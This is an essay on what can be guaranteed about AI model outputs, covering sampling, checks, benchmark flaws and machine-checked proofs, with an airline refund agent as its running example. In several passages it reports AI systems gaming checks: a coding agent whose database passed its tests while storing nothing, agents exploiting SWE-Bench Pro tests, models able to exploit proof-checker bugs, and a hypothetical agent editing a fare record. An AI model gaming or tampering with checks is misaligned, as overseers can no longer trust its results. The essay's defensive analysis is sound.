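# What can and cannot be guaranteed about the outputs of AI models

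## What a check, a guarantee and a degraded answer are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It builds its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so the same question can produce a right answer one time and a wrong or harmful one the next. Companies that deploy such models offer filters, test results, confidence scores, signatures and mathematical proofs as reasons to rely on the output. These reasons differ a great deal in strength. A proof can cover every possible case of a narrow property, while a test result covers only the cases that someone ran.

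An agent is a language model inside ordinary software that turns some of the model's text into actions. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, answers questions about the airline's rules, quotes the policy document and issues refunds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on a wrong answer from a chatbot that did part of this job. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused the partial refund. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal held the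 airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of program the chatbot was, and it may not have been a language model, but the ruling on responsibility does not depend on that.

### How a model draws an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the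 process repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a support agent handles a refund request. The agent has four candidate tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, so if a thousand customers sent the identical message, about 19 would get a denial. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of denial to about 0.1%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 7.9%, but no temperature above zero removes it. Some decoders discard all but the few highest-ranked tokens. Keeping three would remove the denial here, but the cutoff goes by rank regardless of meaning, so a denial that ranked first in another conversation would survive.

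Sampling a single unlikely token matters more in an agent than in a chat. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so two runs that differ at one point can diverge from then on. An agent's software then executes the finished text as a command, so a difference of a few characters can turn an order lookup into an escalation.

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs varied because servers process many customers' requests together in batches. Computers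 round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and the size of the batch affects that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference is enough to change which one scores higher. After the researchers installed routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions.

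Most services have not accepted that tradeoff. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), from November, still describes the batch effect as a problem for anyone who assumes that temperature zero gives repeatable outputs. The size of the effect varies by model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini, by now an old and small model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Repeatability also doesn't ensure correctness, since an agent can give all thousand customers the same wrong refund rule.

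### What a claim can be about

"The airline's agent is accurate" could be a claim about any of four things, and evidence for one often does not apply to another.

A claim could concern one output, for example that a reply quotes the refund clause word for word. It could concern one action, such as a refund of $380 to a particular card. An output can be fine while the action is wrong, for instance when the agent writes a polite and accurate message and then pays the refund twice. A claim about the model covers its behaviour over many inputs, such as the share of policy questions it answers correctly. A claim could also concern the whole system in use, which includes the policy document, the booking database, the payment software, the retries after a timeout, the staff who handle escalations and the customers.

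Most published results are about models, although most buyers care about the systems that use them. An excellent model that reads last year's policy document will give last year's rules. Even a poor model cannot overpay anyone if the payment software rejects every refund above the fare. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on the evidence behind safety claims, therefore argues that testing a model is not the same as testing the system around it.

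### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example in the airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An exact statement of the property an output or system must have | "No refund exceeds the fare that the customer paid." |
| Mechanical check | A fixed procedure that decides whether an output has a stated property, without anyone's judgment | A program compares the refund with the fare in the booking record. |
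| Sound check | A check that never passes an output that violates the specification | No refund above the fare ever gets through. |
| Permissive check | A check that never blocks an output that satisfies the specification | No refund at or below the fare ever gets stuck. |
| Guarantee | A claim that holds for every case in a stated range, given stated assumptions | "Whatever the model writes, no refund above the fare goes out, provided the booking record is right." |
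| Trusted base | Everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold and that the guarantee does not itself check | The booking record, the comparison program and the payment software |
| Label | The known correct answer against which someone scores an output | A policy expert's ruling that this customer cannot claim after travel |

Soundness and permissiveness are each trivial to achieve alone. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a program that blocks everything is sound and a program that passes everything is permissive. A vendor who advertises only that a filter "never lets a bad refund through" has therefore promised little, since a filter that blocked every refund would also meet that claim. Achieving both properties at once, which Amer and colleagues call exactness, is the hard part. Exactness is easy when the check compares a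 refund with a fare. But nobody has an exact specification for "the answer is true and does not mislead a grieving customer", so the question of a sound check hardly arises.

The trusted base is the part of a guarantee that people most often leave out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) lists its trusted base in full. The paper proves a safety property of a small agent framework, the software layer that carries out an agent's actions, on the assumption that the model might request any action at all. The proof still relies on the policy as written, the correspondence between events in the mathematical description and effects in the real world, the proof-checking program and its compiler, and a short piece of connecting code. The method is attractive because it doesn't require trusting the model, but it does require trusting the policy. If the airline sets the refund cap at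 $5,000 when it meant $500, a proof that no refund exceeds the cap is still valid.

### Four claims from 10,000 clean tests

Suppose the airline runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no refund that its policy forbids. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* distinguishes four claims that people draw from such a result, using the similar case of a charity's agent that must keep donors' details confidential. It argues that people move from the weakest claim to the strongest without noticing.

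The weakest claim is that no failure was seen. Supporting this claim requires a record of the tests and some reason to think that the scoring would have caught a failure. If the scorers read only the agent's messages, they would count a conversation as clean even if the agent issued a forbidden refund through the payment software while sending a message that looked harmless. The scorers also need correct labels for cases where the policy is intricate.

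Saying that the agent passed the test claims a little more, because a test has a pass mark and is supposed to measure something. The airline would need to have set the pass mark beforehand and to show that the test conversations exercise the refund rules. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports, as scientists do with experiments. A system can pass its tests without having the property they were meant to check. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests even though it had stopped storing data, because the test values followed a predictable pattern and the program could calculate each one on request. Nobody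 had written down that a database must keep what users put into it, and the test data did not resemble what real users store. Lorica notes that fixing one of these faults would not necessarily have fixed the other.

A claim that failures will be rare in use covers future conversations as well as the tested ones. To support it, the airline must show that its test conversations resemble live ones in their mix of questions, languages and awkward circumstances, and that the deployed system is the one it tested. Customers who search for a phrasing that gets them a refund need separate treatment, because they do not behave like a random sample. If the tests were independent draws from live traffic, the airline could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but this conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE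 reveals*, from October 2026, reports on a study of 50 attempts to build agents for 25 tasks. Systems that scored above 90 on the examples they had been given averaged 9.9 on unseen tests, partly because the solutions fitted little beyond those examples.

No number of tests can establish that failure is impossible. Establishing that requires an argument that covers every case, including the cases nobody thought of. An instruction such as "never issue a refund after travel" in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, is more text for the model to condition on. It changes the probability of a refund but does not rule one out. Further training changes the model's parameters, but it does not prove that a property holds in every case either. Payment software that rejects a refund once the booking record shows completed travel would provide the guarantee, if there were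 also grounds for trusting the record and the software. The 10,000 tests could then help find mistakes in this trusted base.

### Three strengths of assurance

Moon and Varshney sort guarantees by the range of situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the cases tested. A distributional one covers a stated distribution of inputs, for example "policy questions as customers asked them in October", and allows for some failures within it. A universal one covers every case in its range and allows none. Each range normally contains the one before. The first two claims from the 10,000 tests are empirical in this sense, the prediction of rare failures is distributional, and the claim of impossibility is universal. ("Guarantee" is a generous word for the empirical level, where the only cases in range are the ones somebody has already looked at.)

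Moon and Varshney place attempts to break a model with hostile questions at the empirical level, and they allow that training a model towards good behaviour can reach the distributional level when its assumptions hold. That second placement seems too generous, because training alone produces no figure for any named distribution of inputs; someone still has to measure one. But they are right that methods that depend on what the model has learned have not reached the universal level, and that the universal results they describe concern the software around the model. Amer and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a system to distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectations. Reliability is also distinct from safety, since a system can do its task consistently and still do harm.

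A guarantee's strength also has to be considered together with what it covers. A universal guarantee about refund amounts does not show whether the agent's sentences are true, and Moon and Varshney place truthfulness outside the scope of their method. The airline can therefore get its strongest assurance about payments and a much weaker one about advice, which was the subject of Moffatt's complaint.

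### Wrong, doubtful and silently worse answers

A customer asks the airline's agent whether she can claim the bereavement fare after her trip, which the policy does not allow. If the agent replies that she can claim it within 90 days, the reply is wrong, and anyone who knows the correct answer can establish that from this one reply.

The agent might instead reply that it found no passage on completed trips, that she should not rely on a refund, and that a member of staff will confirm. This is a flagged doubtful answer. It is less useful than a correct answer, but it tells her before she pays that the refund is uncertain. A link to the policy page is not such a flag. Air Canada pointed to its link, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

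A silently worse answer is harder to recognise. Suppose the agent looked up the clause and quoted it last month, but this month the document search is failing and the agent answers from whatever the model retained in training, in the same confident tone. Or the model itself may have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name without announcing it. The answer she gets may still be right, but the service has become worse and nobody has told her. Comparing her reply with a label will not reveal the decline. Detecting it requires a comparison with last month's service over many conversations, or a record of which model and which document produced each reply.

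## The parts of an answer a machine can check

Suppose a customer has paid $1,240 for a flight to a funeral, has not yet travelled, and asks the airline's AI agent about the bereavement fare. The agent replies that the reduced fare is $860, so the airline owes her $380. It quotes the policy ("The reduced fare is not available once travel is complete"), concludes that she can claim until the day she leaves, and advises her to claim today rather than wait for the death certificate. It also writes a few lines of code to calculate the refund and sends the payment software a command to refund that amount.

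| Property | In this reply | What a check needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The refund command has a card reference and an amount | A parser, which compares text with a grammar | Whether the amount is right |
| Arithmetic | 1,240 − 860 = 380 | Recomputation | Whether $860 is the right fare |
| Quotation | The policy sentence | A string search in the policy document | Whether the next sentence makes an exception |
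| Behaviour of code | The lines that compute the refund | Tests with known results | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Support | "You can claim until the day you leave" | Interpretation of the quoted sentence | Whether the policy is current |
| Truth about the world | She has not yet flown | Evidence outside the text, such as the boarding record | Errors in that evidence |
| Good advice | Claim today | Her circumstances and what matters to her | Whether another adviser would agree |

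A program can check the format, the sum, the quotation and the test results without human judgment, but someone still has to decide exactly what each check should accept. An exact string search will reject a correct quotation if a line break interrupts the passage in the policy document. A search that ignores line breaks and punctuation will accept that quotation, but it will also accept one with a missing comma, even where the comma changes the meaning.

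Whether a quotation supports a claim is harder to check. The quoted sentence rules out claims after travel, but that doesn't mean she can claim until the day she leaves, because the policy could also set a deadline a week before departure. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator marked 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful to their source, unfaithful, or unclear. Language models given the same task disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 29% of the sentences, depending on the model and the dataset. A model's opinion about support may therefore be useful, but it is not a mechanical check.

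Checking a claim about the world requires evidence from outside the reply. It is easier to check consistency, which means testing whether the parts of an answer fit together. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, gives the example of a transaction whose inputs must equal its outputs, and calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. Here the refund and the reduced fare add up to the price she paid, but they would still add up if the true reduced fare were $900 and the agent had used the wrong figure throughout.

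A program can also check whether the agent had the evidence it needed, even when it cannot check the conclusion. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) tested a rule that looked for confident diagnoses made without necessary information, such as laboratory results, in fictional medical cases. After calibration, the rule flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had missed, and no others. The cases were few and Yin ruled on the disputed one, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. The airline could use the same kind of check to block any statement about a customer's fare unless the agent had first opened her booking.

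### Answers that are cheap to verify

Some answers take a lot of work to find and very little to verify. Cook's term for whatever makes the quick verification possible is a certificate. Take the task of splitting 2,027,651,281 into two smaller factors. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order has to make more than 4,500 divisions before reaching one that works, 44,021. Verifying the answer 44,021 × 46,061 takes one multiplication:

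- 44,021 × 46,000 = 2,024,966,000
- 44,021 × 61 = 2,685,281
- The sum is 2,027,651,281.

With this search method, finding the factors takes about ten times as much work when the number has two more digits, but multiplying them to check the answer takes only slightly longer. The multiplication is just as conclusive if a model guessed the factors or reached them by faulty reasoning. The trusted base is the multiplication and the number in the question.

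A certificate covers only the claim it belongs to. Multiplying the two factors does not show that they are prime, so a prime factorisation would need a further check on each. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent for a way to reach the funeral by Friday noon for under $900. The agent may have to search thousands of combinations of flights, but a program can confirm a proposed itinerary by looking up its flights, adding the prices and comparing the times. Those checks do not show that the itinerary is the cheapest. Some optimisation problems do have certificates for claims of this kind. The solver supplies a lower bound on the cost that anyone can verify, and a plan whose cost equals the bound must be the cheapest.

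### Confirming an answer and showing that none is missing

Yin distinguishes two things a check might establish about a set of proposed answers. Correctness means that every proposed answer has the required property. Completeness means that everything with the property is among the proposed answers. Neither implies the other, but users often assume that a set that passes a correctness check is also complete.

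In one of Yin's mathematics problems, the true answers were 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the condition, found that it held, and passed the answer. The equation x² = 2x, which has the same two solutions, shows how this happens. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 2 and loses the solution x = 0. Substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, which is correct, and the checker doesn't try 0 because it tests only the proposed answer. An algebra program can catch this error by rewriting the equation as x(x − 2) = 0, deriving the full solution set {0, 2}, and comparing it with the proposed set {2}. The sets differ, so the program rejects the answer.

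In a run on 20 problems, Yin's checker tested answers at sample points and wrongly passed three, each time because the sample did not include the missed value or gap. A denser sample makes such misses rarer but cannot rule them out, because some values always lie between the points.

Completeness also depends on a domain that someone has stated in advance. Yin's example is polynomial equations of degree four or less with real coefficients, which a program can recognise before it starts. "Whatever the solver manages to solve" would be circular. (Degree four is stricter than necessary. General formulas stop there, but Sturm's theorem, from the nineteenth century, counts the real roots of a polynomial of any degree, and a count is enough to show that a list of real roots is complete.)

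Yin argues that for questions about the open world, such as diagnosis or fact-checking, a check can at best confirm claims against evidence. This seems right, though Yin adds that a check can show an answer is complete within a set of formal rules. If the airline keeps all its fares and their conditions in a table, a program can go through every row and show that the agent has missed none that the customer qualifies for, but it cannot show that the table includes a fare the airline announced this morning.

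Yin acknowledges that the distinction is decades old in the study of program verification. The checks also did not make the system more accurate. In three runs on 20 problems, the version with checks solved 16, 15 and 13, while the model alone solved all 20 each time. The system first split each problem into parts, and when a part is wrong, the checker can only confirm an answer to the wrong question. Since the model alone had no room to improve, the result doesn't show that checks are useless on harder problems, but it does show that adding them can reduce accuracy.

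### Tasks without one right output

Both correctness and completeness presuppose a fact about which answers are right. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have no determinate right output, so no model can be fully reliable at them. The argument uses information theory. Let X be what the model sees and Y the target output. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the target is before anyone sees the input, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how many of those bits the input removes. The reliability ceiling of the task is

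R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

Suppose the airline's customers need one of eight equally common answers, so that H(Y) is 3 bits. One customer's message leaves two possible answers, because the right one depends on whether she has already flown, which she doesn't say. The message provides 2 of the 3 bits, so the ceiling is 2/3. A larger model has the same ceiling, because it too works only from the input, and processing cannot add information about the target that the input lacks. The ceiling is a share of information, not a success rate, which here would be one half for a model that guessed between the two remaining answers.

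Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a resolvable part and a subjective part. In the example it is all resolvable, because the booking record supplies the third bit. This gives three classes of task:

- Fully verifiable tasks, such as arithmetic, have no shortfall.
- Ideally verifiable tasks, such as factual questions, have a shortfall that more context could remove.
- Unverifiable tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended advice, depend on context that "has no fixed value", so some of the shortfall is permanent.

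The last class depends on Majumdar's assumption that nobody can state the value of the subjective context. This assumption does not follow from the mathematics. In the formula, the subjective context is a random variable with some value in each case, and anyone who could state that value would close the gap. The ceiling also depends on which outputs count as the same. Two programs with different variable names are different texts, and Majumdar gives code a ceiling of 1 only by counting programs as equivalent if they pass the same tests. A similar allowance for prose would raise its ceiling too.

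A summary with two readers tests the assumption well. Suppose one reader accepts a summary of the bereavement policy and another rejects it because it omits an exception for open-return tickets. If they learn that the summary is for a customer with a fixed return date, they may well agree, in which case the missing context had a definite value that nobody had supplied. If they still disagree about whether the condolences should come before the bad news, Majumdar's description fits better.

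Studies show that annotators disagree for several reasons. For *LOOMSUM* (2026), three annotators rated summaries independently and gave identical ratings in 69.4% to 74.8% of cases, depending on the quality they were rating. They then discussed their sharpest disagreements to reach a consensus, which makes sense only if some ratings are better than others. For *MAPLE* (2026), two annotators marked the sentences in medical articles that reported particular facts about a trial. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.93 for facts that the articles state almost word for word, such as funding. It fell to 0.44 for the comparison treatment, because some trials of combined therapies do not clearly separate it from the treatment under study. Carelessness also contributes to disagreement. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the annotators passed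 attention checks.

Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence that a task has no right output. Majumdar's point about scoring is stronger. If a task allows several legitimate outputs and the scorer compares each answer with only one of them, chosen at random, some of the variation in scores comes from which one was chosen. For the policy summary, the airline would do better to specify the reader, check for named omissions and contradictions, and have people judge the tone.

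### Software tests as incomplete specifications

Code is the best-studied case, because a computer can run it. A test supplies an input and compares the result with an expected one. A set of tests is therefore a specification by example, and passing it guarantees nothing about the inputs and properties it doesn't cover.

SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The rest pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the change has broken nothing else. OpenAI and outside engineers assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three experts reviewed each one to remove faulty tasks.

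OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that serious faults remained in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For one task from the project pylint, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not specify. One task from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

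These tests are not permissive in the sense defined earlier. The audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more flawed ones. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated. Overly strict tests also reward a model's prior exposure to the project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning cited a parameter that the task did not mention, which it recalled from the project's release notes.

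Tests can also pass incorrect code. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set, as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents under human supervision put it at 4.1%. A score on such a benchmark includes both wrong passes and wrong failures, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

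A project may reject a solution even if it deserves to pass its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the decisions of maintainers, the people who choose which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Their reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted and approved only 68% of them, so their judgment was noisy. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The newest model was from 2025, and none of the models could revise its work after feedback, so the share may be quite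 different for current agents.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is an attempt to write more of the maintainers' requirements down. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain, more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Their criteria go beyond ordinary tests:

- The grader runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes there has not captured the problem.
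- Limits on files and changed lines catch solutions that alter more than they need to.
- A language model reviews style and design against written instructions.
- Another model adapts the reference tests to a solution's own function names, so that a case like `get_annotation` does not count as a failure.

Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. It called the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. The solution fails the maintainer's criterion because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

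Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code. This is the completeness problem again, since a test of the reported case cannot reveal the other one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, so stricter criteria explain only part of the fall.

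These scores still only predict what maintainers would accept, because the maintainers wrote their criteria in advance and did not review each solution, and some criteria depend on a language model's judgment. Adapting the tests makes the grading more permissive, but it adds a model to the trusted base. The maintainers' original code was also an imperfect standard, since in 80% of the tasks Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted.

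### Three causes of a misleading pass

A bad output can pass a check because the check did not run properly, its specification was too weak, or the system under test interfered with it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three causes for the automatic checks that developers use to reward models during training. The distinction applies equally well to the airline's program that compares each refund with the fare.

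A check can fail to run properly. If the booking database times out, for example, no comparison takes place, and the payment software may treat the absence of an objection as approval. Yin found a real example in NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit for checking model outputs. Setting the fact-checking option without enabling the check itself produced no error message, and statements that contradicted the facts passed in all 30 trials. The remedy is to add a third result, "not checked", which the payment software must never treat as a pass. Faulty runs can also produce misleading failures. Zhang and colleagues describe a training system that discards results when a fault in the environment, rather than the model, may have caused them.

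A weak specification lets a bad output through even when the check runs perfectly. The airline's program might compare each refund with the fare but never add up the refunds, so two $1,000 payments on a $1,240 ticket would both pass. The fast database that no longer stored its users' data passed its tests for the same reason. Trying to defeat the check may expose such a weakness, but rerunning it will not. Lu and colleagues had each task's author act as a lazy or hostile programmer and look for a wrong solution that passed. The author then wrote an unusual correct solution to see whether it failed.

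An agent needs access to tamper with a check. If the airline's agent can edit the booking record, it can raise the recorded fare and then issue a refund that passes the comparison. Coding agents often work on the same machine as the tests, so they may be able to change the tests or find the answer there. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes exploits of this kind. The organisation addressed them by hiding the project's history from the agent and blocking network access. A more detailed specification would not have stopped them. The airline has to keep the fare record, the comparison program and its result where the agent cannot change them.

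## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Suppose the airline's refund program pays back the difference if a customer paid more than the reduced fare, and otherwise refunds nothing. The airline wants to be sure that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. If the customer paid more than the reduced fare, the refund is the payment minus that fare, which cannot exceed the payment because the fare is zero or more. If the customer paid the reduced fare or less, the refund is zero, which cannot exceed the payment either. These are the only two cases, so the claim holds for any payment and any reduced fare.

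Anyone can check this argument by reading it. But a proof about a real program can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and no one would read that much without missing something, so a computer has to check it.

### How a proof checker works

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs in which a person or a model writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small component called the kernel checks that each theorem follows from the definitions and a few axioms, statements the system accepts without proof.

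The kernel relies on an idea from programming, where every value has a type, such as "number" or "text". In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a value of that type:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "P(n) holds for every amount n" is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of P(n). The function is a finite text, but it covers infinitely many amounts.

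To check a proof, the kernel works out its type by fixed rules and compares that type with the theorem. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so a proof is a certificate, like the two factors of a large number. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) therefore considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models. If a model "hallucinates" a proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A rejection shows only that this proof is faulty, and the theorem may still be true.

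Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much reading a machine-checked proof can save. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took about a year to repair. The version he published in 1995 has 129 pages. Anthropic has since had a team of Claude agents write a proof in Lean, which took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read those lines to accept the result. A sceptic has to trust the kernel and Lean's three standard axioms, and be satisfied that the final theorem is Fermat's. To check this last point, Anthropic used a comparator program, which confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean.

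### What remains trusted

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) follows a problem from its informal wording to a formal statement, then to a proof, and then to the kernel's check of that proof. Only the kernel's check provides mathematical certainty, and people have to validate everything before and after it by other means. Trusting a proof about software mainly means trusting the checker, the mathematical model of the program or machine, and the statement being proved.

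The checker is software and may have bugs. Lean (2026), the project that develops the proof assistant, lists independent kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and anyone can build another. If several kernels accept a proof, a false theorem could get through only if all of them had an exploitable error. Checking with several kernels matters more when a model writes the proof, because a model that tries thousands of variations until one passes may well find a flaw that a careless human author would be unlikely to hit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that models can find bugs in the Lean environment that make a proof look accepted when the kernel has not properly verified it.

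A proof needs the model because a theorem about a program is, strictly, a theorem about a mathematical description of it. For example, SP1 is a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and a number of its internal rules have been proved to match the corresponding instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. According to the Ethereum Foundation, these proofs rely on a formal description of RISC-V that a separate group maintains, on the tools that translate this description and SP1's rules into Lean, and on the theorem statements and their assumptions. An error in a translation tool could make the proofs true of something other than SP1.

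*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) shows how much care it takes to model a program accurately. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, from C into Lean. One function calculates how many numbers a range contains. It uses C's unsigned arithmetic, in which a result that exceeds the maximum wraps around and starts again from zero. The Lean copy reproduces this wraparound. Ordinary whole numbers would have been easier to reason about, but proofs based on them would have missed any error the wraparound causes. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent then reviewed the work. Confidence that a copy matches the real program therefore depends on tests and an AI model's judgment, however rigorous the proofs about the copy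 are. By 9 November 2026, about 16% of CPython had passed this process.

A compression library gives a clear case of bugs outside a proof's boundary. According to Lean, an AI converted the widely used library zlib into Lean, passed its test suite, and proved a theorem about it: if the software compresses some data and then decompresses the result, it returns the original data, provided that the data fit within a stated size limit. (A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy this theorem too. It doesn't show that files get smaller or that other programs can open them.)

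For a post on kirancodes.me, the author asked Claude to attack a verified Lean compression library of this kind, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the proofs would not lead Claude to give up. Over one night Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that test software with random or altered inputs to find crashes. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code. The runs exposed two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs. The theorem about the library was still true, but anyone who uses the library also runs Lean's runtime.

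### Proofs that existing libraries do not crash

Until recently, proofs about software took experts years, so they existed for only a few programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published results for a large set of ordinary programs. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to part of a library. The programmer who wrote it expects the library to handle any bytes, so the entry point can also serve as a specification.

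Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code and that must hold whenever the program reaches it. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try a noticeable share of them.

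The usual way to cover all inputs at once is to find an invariant, a statement that is true when the program starts and that every step preserves. Suppose a program reads a file of n bytes and keeps its position in a variable i. The invariant is that i never exceeds n. It holds at the start because i is 0. On each pass, the program checks that i is less than n before it reads one byte and adds 1 to i, so i still cannot exceed n. The program therefore never reads past the end of the file, whatever the file's contents or length, and we can prove this by examining only the code of the loop.

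Machine code needs many such arguments because every instruction that touches memory could go wrong. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) both give a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq proofs. A binary, or compiled program, of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, roughly 33 per instruction. Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the whole project took a few weeks.

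A false claim can't be proved, so trying to prove that a library never crashes also exposes its bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Some had gone undetected for years. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Finding these bugs may be the most immediately useful result of the project, since a maintainer can confirm the overflow by running the input that triggers it, without having to trust the proofs.

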